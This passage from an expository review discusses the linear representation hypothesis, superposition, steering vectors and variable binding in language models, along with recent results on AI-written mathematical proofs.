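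Models also rely less on their feed-forward networks when the answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of these networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17% when BLOOM only had to copy a colour word from the prompt, but by 73% when it had to capitalise the word.

Ordinary analogy arithmetic works less well on a language model's activations, perhaps because they mix meaning with spelling and other information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to filter out everything but the meaning. Attention consists of many units called heads. For each head, the product of two weight matrices, $O$ and $V$, determines which information it copies. Feucht and colleagues took the 80 heads in Llama 2 7B that were most involved in copying word meanings and added up their products:

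$$L=\sum_{\text{heads}}OV.$$

Feucht and colleagues multiplied each word's activation by the filter $L$ before doing the arithmetic. For questions such as Athens − Greece + China, accuracy rose from 47% to 80%. A second filter, built from attention heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance. They could reduce the filters from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy, so a small part of the activation space is enough for these analogies.

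Feucht and colleagues' test was stricter than the usual one because it allowed the question words as answers, but easier because the program chose only among the words in that task, not the whole vocabulary. They did the arithmetic themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model uses these offsets.

### Reading relations with a matrix

Paccanaro and Hinton's work on family trees showed that a matrix can represent more relations than a single offset can. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for similar matrices in language models not designed to use them.

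Suppose a model is completing "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation at "Davis" in a middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between make $F$ a complicated function, but close to any particular activation $s_0$ it is approximately

$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0)=Ws+b.$$

The matrix $W$ contains the derivatives of $F$, which measure how much a small change in each entry of $s$ changes each entry of the result. Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W$ and $b$ for each of eight musicians and averaged them. They also scaled $W$ up, since it tended to underestimate the size of the changes. If the model's computation is nearly linear, the same $W$ and $b$ should predict its answers for other musicians.

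They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. Adding a single vector instead matched the model less often, so these relations generally aren't simple offsets. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time. GPT-J still correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so it must retrieve those names in some other way.

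Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the map reads. To make GPT-J answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final activation $o'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and compared it with Davis's own, $o$. Running the map backwards gives the change to make in the middle layer:

$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o).$$

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse, because inverting $W$ can turn small errors into large ones. In the relations they examined closely, the edit worked about as well as replacing Davis's activation with Stevens's. Across relations, the edits succeeded more often where the map predicted the model's answers well (correlation 0.84). They counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct, so the scores for longer names may be too high.

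The maps can also recover facts that are missing from a model's output. In one prompt, Hernandez and colleagues stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while a linear map applied to the activation at the subject, such as "England", gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

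Some maps may score well by always producing the same word, if that word is the right answer for most examples of a relation. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) finds that similar maps do 33 to 37 percentage points better than this kind of guessing, so default answers explain only part of their success.

A map may represent something more general than its own relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations. Some maps worked on more than 70% of another relation's cases. For example, maps for the gender people associate with an occupation and with a university degree could partly replace each other. The map for a word's first letter even worked for superlatives, probably because "great" and "greatest" begin with the same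 token. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps read general properties, such as "country" or "gender". This is more like looking up an entry in a description of the subject than applying the father rule, which picks out a particular relation between two people.

They also compressed all 47 matrices, which have about 788 million entries in total, into a system with fewer than a million. The smaller system predicted the answers better than the original matrices did. Such compression would be surprising if each relation needed a separate mechanism.

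Grammatical relations fit the linear account especially well. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for relations between forms of a word, a matrix without the added vector $b$ matches the model's answers about 90% of the time.

Lee and colleagues report a possible explanation for the difference between capitals and CEOs. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found that linear maps tend to work when the two items in a pair often occur together in the training data, and to fail when they rarely do. Countries often occur with their capitals, but companies rarely occur with their CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that there are too many possible names for a linear code at one layer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models on texts that mention some CEOs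 more often. If frequency is the cause, those CEOs should become easier to read with a linear map.

### Finding the right feature in Othello

Researchers can also miss a direction by looking for the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a small transformer trained only on records of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes trained to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's reached about 99% in a middle layer.

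Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other, but a linear probe can't always do so. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. The disc is black when $t$ and $m$ are equal and white when they differ. A probe that compares a weighted sum of $t$ and $m$ with a single threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

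The first probes therefore seemed to count against linear representation, even though the network had a clear linear code for a different feature. Any failed probe may have tested for the wrong feature, so it is hard to rule out that a network stores a concept as a direction. The successful probes alone don't show that the network uses that direction to choose its moves.

### More features than dimensions

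If each feature needed its own direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 numbers in its activations could store only 4,096 features. Superposition avoids this limit by letting the directions overlap. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write an activation in superposition as

$$h=b+\sum_i x_iW_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $x_i$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector.

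For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, as Hinton and colleagues had already found for their overlapping zones.

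Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in size. Among 100,000 random directions, fewer than one pair on average would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. A network could therefore have many times more features than dimensions, with little interference between any two of them.

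Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the corresponding directions. Training reduces

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|x_i|,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ determines how strongly training favours short lists of active features. For instance, a researcher might let the autoencoder learn 16,000 directions for activations with 4,096 entries, of which only a few dozen are active on any one token. The researcher chooses the size of the list, so the number of directions it contains isn't an independent count of the model's concepts.

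A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, can find a feature's direction without examples labelled with that feature. Huben and colleagues (2024) used one to find a direction in a small model that was active for words beginning with "w". Templeton and colleagues (2024) found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and flattery. When they strengthened the bridge direction, the model's answers focused more on the bridge.

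However, favoring short lists can hide structure. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0), "car" has (0, 1), and a red car has the activation (1, 1). The autoencoder can use both directions with strengths of 1, for a total of 2, or it can learn a separate direction for red cars, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of only 1.41. If red cars are common enough in its training data, it may learn the separate direction. This would look like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node for "A&B", which has no parts, even if the model itself combines "red" and "car". The features an autoencoder finds therefore can't by themselves show whether a network's concepts have parts.

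### What right angles show

Park and colleagues also found that the vectors for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are nearly perpendicular under their way of measuring angles. They took this as evidence that the geometry of the model reflects the structure of the concepts. But Golechha and Nandi (2024) pointed out that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

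A later test used categories. If "mammal" adds something independent to "animal", the difference mammal − animal should be at right angles to animal. Park and colleagues reported a cosine close to zero, whereas replacing "animal" with a random vector $r$ gave a clearly different result. That comparison was bound to come out differently, because

$$(\text{mammal}-r)\cdot r=\text{mammal}\cdot r-\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

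The first term on the right is close to zero for almost any random vector, but the second term is never close to zero. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening, a standard way of rescaling data, can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal. The directions may still be real, but right angles between them are weak evidence that the model has learned how the concepts are related.

### Circles and rings

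Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and one direction points towards Monday. Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of about 0.62 along it, so this value alone doesn't distinguish them. The value along a second direction, at right angles to the first, does, because it is positive for Tuesday and negative for Sunday. Other researchers have found that numbers are represented as points on spirals.

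Lee and colleagues count these circles as exceptions to the strong form of the hypothesis. Yao and colleagues disagree, because a circle lies in a plane, and planes are objects of linear algebra just as lines are. They consider "day of the week" a linear feature with two dimensions.

The broader definition is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Any seven points fit in a flat space of six dimensions, so a hypothesis that allows any number of dimensions would hold for the seven days of the week however they were arranged. The hypothesis is informative only if it limits the number of dimensions in advance.

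Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to store and repeat sequences, and found that the networks encoded a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. A single direction can't capture this arrangement. Suppose four points lie at distance 1 from the centre, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four more lie at distance 2 in the same directions. No straight line separates the two groups, because any line with all the outer points on one side has the inner points on that side too. A probe would have to measure distance from the centre, which is not a linear function of the coordinates. The result refutes the claim that all neural networks store concepts as directions, but it doesn't show that language models store order in layers, since the networks tested were small and recurrent.

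### When steering fails

If a behaviour has a direction, adding that direction to a model's activations should produce the behaviour reliably. A common method collects pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows the behaviour. It averages the differences between their activations and adds the result, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, while the model generates text:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i^+-h_i^-),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

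Tan and colleagues (2024) found that such steering vectors often work on average but have little effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Braun investigated why, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality.

Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each and leaves out most of what changed. Braun also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

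Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions, yet the vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same sets of questions. This makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for a behaviour.

Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction can approximate how a model represents the behaviour. That would explain the pattern, but so would examples that do not isolate the behaviour, or a model that has no single representation covering all of them. Poor steering is evidence against a particular vector, but showing that the representation is curved takes further work.

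A direction may also change with further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version further trained on mathematical reasoning. In each model, a single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the two directions had an average cosine of only about 0.45. The information was still present but along a different direction, somewhat like the gender bias that remained in word vectors after researchers removed the gender direction. The study used only 400 examples, and a classifier using only the words in the questions was 96% accurate, so the direction may reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning.

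### One hypothesis or many

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. The strong form is testable, but most researchers rely on the weak form, which claims only that some features are linear. Its supporters can dismiss any exception by replying that the feature isn't one of the linear ones. By December 2025, more than 600 papers had used the term "linear representation hypothesis", many of them to justify linear methods without testing whether the features were linear.

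To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data for each claim. Researchers should also state how much error they will accept, and whether they claim only that a linear map can extract the feature or also that the model uses it. A claim such as "GPT-J represents the capital of a country linearly in its middle layers" could then be shown to be false. However, evidence for one model or feature would no longer automatically count as evidence for another.

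Yao and colleagues add that "direction" can refer to different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe is a set of weights for measuring an activation. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often compare them by their cosine, but they change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1), with a cosine of 1. If we stretch the second axis by a factor of 10, the displacement becomes (1, 10), and the probe has to become (1, 0.1) to give the same readings. The cosine falls to 0.2, even though the probe's reading of the displacement is still 2.

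This matters in practice because some parts of a transformer have no fixed scale. Attention in its basic form uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying one entry of every query by 10 and dividing the same entry of every key by 10 therefore leaves the model's output unchanged for every text, but it changes the cosines between keys. This means those cosines aren't determined by what the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the running vector between layers, so the objection doesn't apply to every measurement of angles.

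A single study can use "direction" in more than one sense. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a vector connected with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. In one experiment, they added this vector to the model's activations, so its length mattered. In another, they removed the component of the activations along the vector, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept them as valid but argue that they support different claims, so combining them into one finding about a single refusal direction requires further assumptions.

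### Concepts as sets of attributes

A direction can represent an attribute such as "can fly", but many concepts combine several attributes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that each attribute has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and that an item with vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m.$$

Each attribute divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Suppose the first number in a vector measures flying and the second measures hunting, both with a threshold of 0.5. A sparrow at (0.9, 0.1) counts as flying, a wolf at (0.1, 0.9) counts as hunting, and an eagle at (0.8, 0.9) counts as both. Adding an attribute narrows a concept, so "flying hunter" falls under "flying thing". The narrowest concept that covers two others has only the attributes they share. Mathematicians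 call a system of concepts ordered this way a lattice.

The proposal shows how something like logical AND and "every eagle is a bird" could arise from directions without stored rules. Xiong tested it on five groups of WordNet concepts, including animals, plants and events, and reports that language models' embeddings reflect these hierarchies. However, GPT-4o supplied the attributes and labeled which items have them, so the embeddings were judged against the output of another language model, which may share the same associations.

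The lattice describes one item at a time, so it doesn't solve the binding problem.

### Directions or curved shapes

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction or a curve by changing an activation in ways that affect the two differently. If the days of the week lie on a circle, rotating the activation reaches every day in order, while repeatedly adding the step from Monday to Tuesday gets as far as Wednesday but never reaches Thursday. If the model's answers follow the rotation but not the repeated addition, that would be good evidence that it uses the circle.

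Removing one direction from the plane of the circle allows an even more specific test. If only the direction towards Monday remains, the model should confuse Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday, but still recognise Monday. This pattern would be much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy, which any damage to an activation could cause.

For a feature such as sentiment, the linear hypothesis predicts that a longer step in the same direction makes the text more positive, and that steps of the same size have similar effects in different sentences. Bad text after a very large step wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, because strong steering can spoil a model's output even if the hypothesis is true. To test for concentric codes, researchers could change an activation's distance from the centre without changing its direction. If the model then behaves as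 if a token had moved to another position, a linear account of position is wrong for that model.

These tests need controls like the ones that exposed the weaknesses of analogy arithmetic. Researchers should fit the line or circle on some items, test it on others, and compare the results with those from random planes and from shuffling the order of the days. They should also give the competing accounts the same number of dimensions, because a plane will nearly always fit the data better than a line.

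## Whether networks bind variables and apply rules to new cases

A direction for "royal" can represent that a sentence mentions someone royal, but not whether the king hit someone or someone hit the king. To represent who hit whom, a network has to bind each person to a role, and to apply a general rule, it has to be able to bind any person to those roles.

Suppose a network has learned to repeat the first word of a pattern, as in "ga ti ga", and is then tested on new words. The classical view predicts clear failures on some new words unless the network has a variable for "the first word", while the connectionist view predicts a gradual loss of accuracy that more varied training should reduce. On the structured-vector view, one vector for the role "first word" should work with any word, though the network may confuse roles whose vectors are similar.

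### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni looked for such gaps in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). They created SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to write out the actions, WALK WALK.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises Lake and Baroni's results for recurrent networks. The networks were almost perfect when the researchers chose the test commands at random, but did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than the training had. They also did very poorly on commands such as "jump twice" when the training included "jump" only by itself, even though they had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice".

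People don't have this difficulty. Anyone who hears that "dax" is a verb can understand "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what daxing is. But *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the biases the networks had memorised were in the training data. "Jump" never occurred with "twice", so a network that treated "jump" as a word that stands alone had learned a real pattern in its examples. Similarly, Marcus's network output 1110 because every number in its training data ended in 0. The 2019 paper also proposes a network that handles word order and word meaning separately, which did much better than other recurrent networks.

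*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used a fairer test, in which recurrent networks had to combine familiar words in new ways, such as "jump around right". The networks now generalised considerably, though still not systematically. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but their mistakes followed no pattern. A network that had mastered "twice" but not "around" should have failed only on "around".

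Lake and Baroni had concluded that systematic composition was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks", but in 2023 they published a way to train networks to do it.

### Practising how to generalise

Their method was meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small tasks, called episodes. In one episode, "dax" might mean red, "wif" might mean green and "dax fep" might mean red red red. The network has to infer that "wif fep" means green green green. The words have different meanings in the next episode, so memorising them doesn't help, and only the skill of combining words carries over.

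The network computes $f_\theta(x, D_k)$, where $x$ is the question, $D_k$ contains the examples from episode $k$, and $\theta$ is the connection strengths. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce errors across all the episodes. After training, $\theta$ is fixed, so the network has to use the examples in a new episode as a language model uses examples in a prompt.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks trained this way match people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. People often use shortcuts when they learn an artificial language, so a perfectly systematic program models them poorly. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the network is a good model of people than that it has learned a rule.

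One objection is that the researchers generate the episodes with a grammar, so the rules are now in the training data instead of the network. Connectionists can accept this, since their view never required unstructured training data. A more practical worry is that a network may improve only at the kind of generalisation it has practised. Practice with new words may not help with longer sequences, although Griffiths and colleagues cite a network that handled longer sequences better after meta-learning on suitable artificial languages.

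### Tags that hold a pair together

SCAN measures only what a network answers, and researchers have since looked for bindings inside language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a model adds matching tags to the words that belong together. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in Peru and Bob lives in Kenya. For pair number $k$, the activations are roughly

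$$h(\text{person}_k)=p_k+\Delta_P(k),\qquad h(\text{country}_k)=c_k+\Delta_C(k),$$

where $p_k$ and $c_k$ represent the words and the two $\Delta$ vectors are the tags. To answer where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. If a researcher exchanges the tags on Peru and Kenya, the model should answer "Peru".

Addition is enough here because a transformer has a separate activation at every word. The tags stand for "pair 1" and "pair 2", not for Alice or Bob, so they can work for any names.

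In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, randomly chosen vectors didn't work as tags, but vectors between or beyond the real tags often did. The model also had trouble distinguishing tags that were close together, whereas a conventional program doesn't confuse memory slots 7 and 8. These mistakes are closer to what the structured-vector view predicts, because they come from similar vectors rather than unfamiliar names.

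Models use more than tags based on a pair's place in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Position worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of a prompt but became unreliable in the middle. The models also used what the paper calls lexical and reflexive mechanisms. If a prompt contains "Ann loves pie" and then asks who loves pie, a positional mechanism retrieves the person in, say, the eighth pair. A lexical one retrieves the person paired with "pie", and a reflexive one points directly to "Ann". Combining the three lets models retrieve pairs throughout a prompt, but the process is less uniform than looking up a numbered record.

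### Following a chain of assignments

Binding becomes harder when the value of a variable is another variable. Consider the program

a = 7; b = a; c = 3; d = b.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs with chains of variable assignments up to four steps long, mixed with irrelevant chains. For example, if a program sets a to 7, b to a and d to b, finding the value of d requires following the chain from d through b and a to 7, while ignoring an irrelevant variable, c.

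The network first predicted numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally developed a mechanism that tracked the bindings from layer to layer and answered accurately. Wu and colleagues hadn't built a memory for variables into the network. If they had stopped training while it still relied on the shortcut, they might have concluded that transformers can't follow variables.

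### A rule over arbitrary words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a task like the "ga ti ga" test that Marcus and colleagues had given to infants. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and one unfinished example, all made from random tokens, such as

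lamp tree lamp / road fish road / sock moon ?

The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "sock". If it were ABB, as in "lamp tree tree", the answer would be "moon". Llama was right 95% of the time. Associations between the words can't explain this, because the words were chosen at random.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, look back from the third word of each example to the earlier copy of the same word. They mainly pass on where that copy stood, not which word it was. "Lamp" and "road" therefore get similar codes, meaning roughly "same as the first", or A.
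2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt to the third word of each finished example. They find A both times and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it. The model answers "sock".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word plays different roles. "Lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but it is A in one and B in the other. They copied the output of a head from one prompt into the other. If the output represents only the word, nothing should change. If it represents the role, the model should switch to the other word. They measured the effect as

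$$s=\big[f_{c^*}(y^*)-f_{c^*}(y)\big]-\big[f_c(y^*)-f_c(y)\big],$$

where $f$ is the model's score for an answer before it computes probabilities, $c$ is the original prompt, $c^*$ is the prompt with the copied output, $y$ is the original answer and $y^*$ is the answer with the roles switched. If "moon" scores 4 points less than "sock" before the change and 1 point more after it, $s$ is 5.

Relatively few heads had a large effect, and they were in the layers and positions that the account predicts. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them. The symbolic induction heads also had almost nothing in common (correlation 0.13) with ordinary induction heads, which copy whatever followed the last occurrence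 of a word.

The experiments that changed the model used sets of 20 prompts, and the copying experiments used only prompts that Llama had answered correctly, so these experiments are better evidence of how the model succeeds than of why it fails the other 5% of the time.

The codes for A and B weren't completely abstract either. Two outputs were most similar when they represented the same role, but coming from the same word also made them somewhat more similar. The "A" for "lamp" therefore differs slightly from the "A" for "road", whereas X in the father rule is the same variable whether it stands for Colin or Anna.

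### Whether every filler gets the same treatment

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when networks learn such codes. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, which gave a vector for each role, $e_A$ and $e_B$. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation $z$ at that word to

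$$z\leftarrow z-e_A+e_B.$$

The words stay the same, so the network should switch to the ABB answer only if it represents roles separately from words. Li and Webb define the flip rate as the share of prompts on which the network switches.

One experiment tied words to roles during training. At the extreme, half the words occurred only as A and the other half only as B. A network can then solve the task without comparing any words, because if "lamp" is always an A, seeing "lamp" in third place is enough to identify the pattern. As more words had fixed roles, the networks remained almost perfect on ordinary test questions, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly 0%. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a variable.

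Other kinds of variety had similar effects:

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Words that can fill either role | Near 0% with none | 98% with all |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

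The networks never learned to answer new questions from only 200 examples. They did learn to when the vocabulary was small, but the flip rate rose sharply only when training continued long after that. Wu and colleagues' transformer also learned a shortcut before it learned a general method.

Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if each word had kept the same role throughout training, but networks with larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

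A simple feed-forward network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Networks therefore don't need a transformer's design to learn role codes. But this network used the same table of word vectors at every position, and its words came from a fixed vocabulary. The experiment therefore didn't test Marcus's problem, in which a test case depends on an input that was always zero in training.

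Li and Webb repeated the experiment on pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", after which the network reads "Bob" and has to answer "tall". Tying words to roles reduced the flip rate from 100% to 44%, so it weakened the tags without removing them. The small transformers also learned only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and applied the pattern differently. Varied data may therefore not fully explain the mechanism in Llama.

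In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether roles and fillers are separate in full-size models. They used tensor products to imitate the activations of seven language models. In one test, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

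They also fitted the imitation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. It would have failed if the model had an unrelated code for every pair of word and role. However, the combination was new only to the imitation, since the language model's training data surely included many sentences about what scientists do. The result is good evidence about how models store familiar pairs, but it doesn't show how they handle a word that never appeared in a given role during training.

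Griffiths and colleagues report that both people and language models judge logical validity partly by what they know about the world. For example, "All roses need water, and tulips need water, so tulips are roses" has the same faulty form as "All roses need water, and Queen Elizabeth roses need water, so Queen Elizabeth roses are roses", but the second argument's true conclusion makes the fault easier to miss. Capital letters or a misspelling can also change whether a model responds safely to a dangerous request. A rule that applies regardless of what fills its variables would not produce these effects alone, but a model could have such a rule and combine it with other influences.

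### Proofs that a machine can check

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Until that year, many researchers had doubted that language models could keep up mathematical reasoning for hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without code or mathematical software.

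On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on hundreds of open research problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent produced nearly all the results from a single prompt.

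About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of their release because they contained errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

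A checked proof can also differ from the proof that people read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution.

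These results would have seemed impossible to many critics of neural networks, but they don't show that the model has logical rules stored inside it. Lean does have explicit rules, which it uses to check whether each line follows from earlier ones, and it accepts a valid proof whether the author reasoned carefully or made a lucky guess. A language model predicts the symbols in a proof as it predicts other tokens. It can write "P, and if P then Q, so Q" without storing a statement of that rule, just as people could speak grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar. Researchers would need interventions like those of Yang and colleagues to find out what the model does, and nobody outside OpenAI can run them on an unreleased model.

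The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends a connectionist view. It argues that people learn formal reasoning with effort, using written symbols as external tools and gradually internalising an imperfect version of them. Mathematicians find proofs mostly by intuition and publish errors surprisingly often. It also notes that Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system, which searched for proofs in Lean, earned only a silver-medal score, while a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

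That comparison is suggestive, but the newer system differed in more than its use of Lean. Gary Marcus has argued the opposite, that recent models succeed partly because they rely on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. He has a good point about models that use such tools, but OpenAI's 2025 model reportedly had none.

Lake and Baroni's 2017 claim that even the best networks can't compose systematically is no longer true in general. The claim that networks need built-in machinery for symbols before they can apply a pattern to arbitrary words doesn't hold either. The argument that networks need more data than people do is stronger. Llama can pick up a pattern from two examples, fewer than the 16 that infants heard, but only after training on trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, and networks trained on that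 little are much less capable.

### What behaviour can show about symbols

Classical theorists inferred that the human mind must use symbols because people can combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now do all three well enough to undermine this inference. For example, about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure not found in any sentence in its training data.

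They think symbols can still be relevant. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish between the problem a system solves and the process it uses. A grammar or a system of logic may best describe the problem, while a network finds approximate solutions by other means. On this account, "the output is the same as the input" describes what a person or network has to do in Marcus's number task, but neither needs to contain that rule.

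Griffiths and colleagues also admit that networks have achieved these results only after training on data from symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code. Classical theorists can therefore argue, as they can about word2vec, that the networks get their structure from people who think in symbols.

Evidence from inside the networks may also support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that abstract thought needs some form of symbol processing. Yang and colleagues suggest that it does, because Llama developed such processing when it learned the task. The network would then be another implementation of a symbol system. This is plausible for the ABA task, where the attention heads separate roles from words and the model fails without those heads. But the codes also contain traces of the words, so Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to accept overlapping vectors as the physical parts of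 a symbol. The structured-vector view fits both the separation and the traces without that assumption.

Griffiths and colleagues accept that finding symbolic processes inside networks could restore the classical explanation. They object only to inferring those processes from behaviour alone. Li and Webb's experiment supports this objection, since networks with and without role codes gave equally good answers.

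Evidence from infants and other animals may give classical theorists a stronger reply. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw much of their evidence from these subjects, which have never studied mathematics or read computer code, and many of which have no language. Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to train networks on the kind of experience children have. So far, networks trained on child-sized amounts of text or on video from a child's point of view don't have strong symbolic abilities. If such a network learned to apply the pattern in "ga ti ga" to new syllables as easily as infants do, the classical argument from infants would be much weaker.

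## Recovering algorithms from small networks

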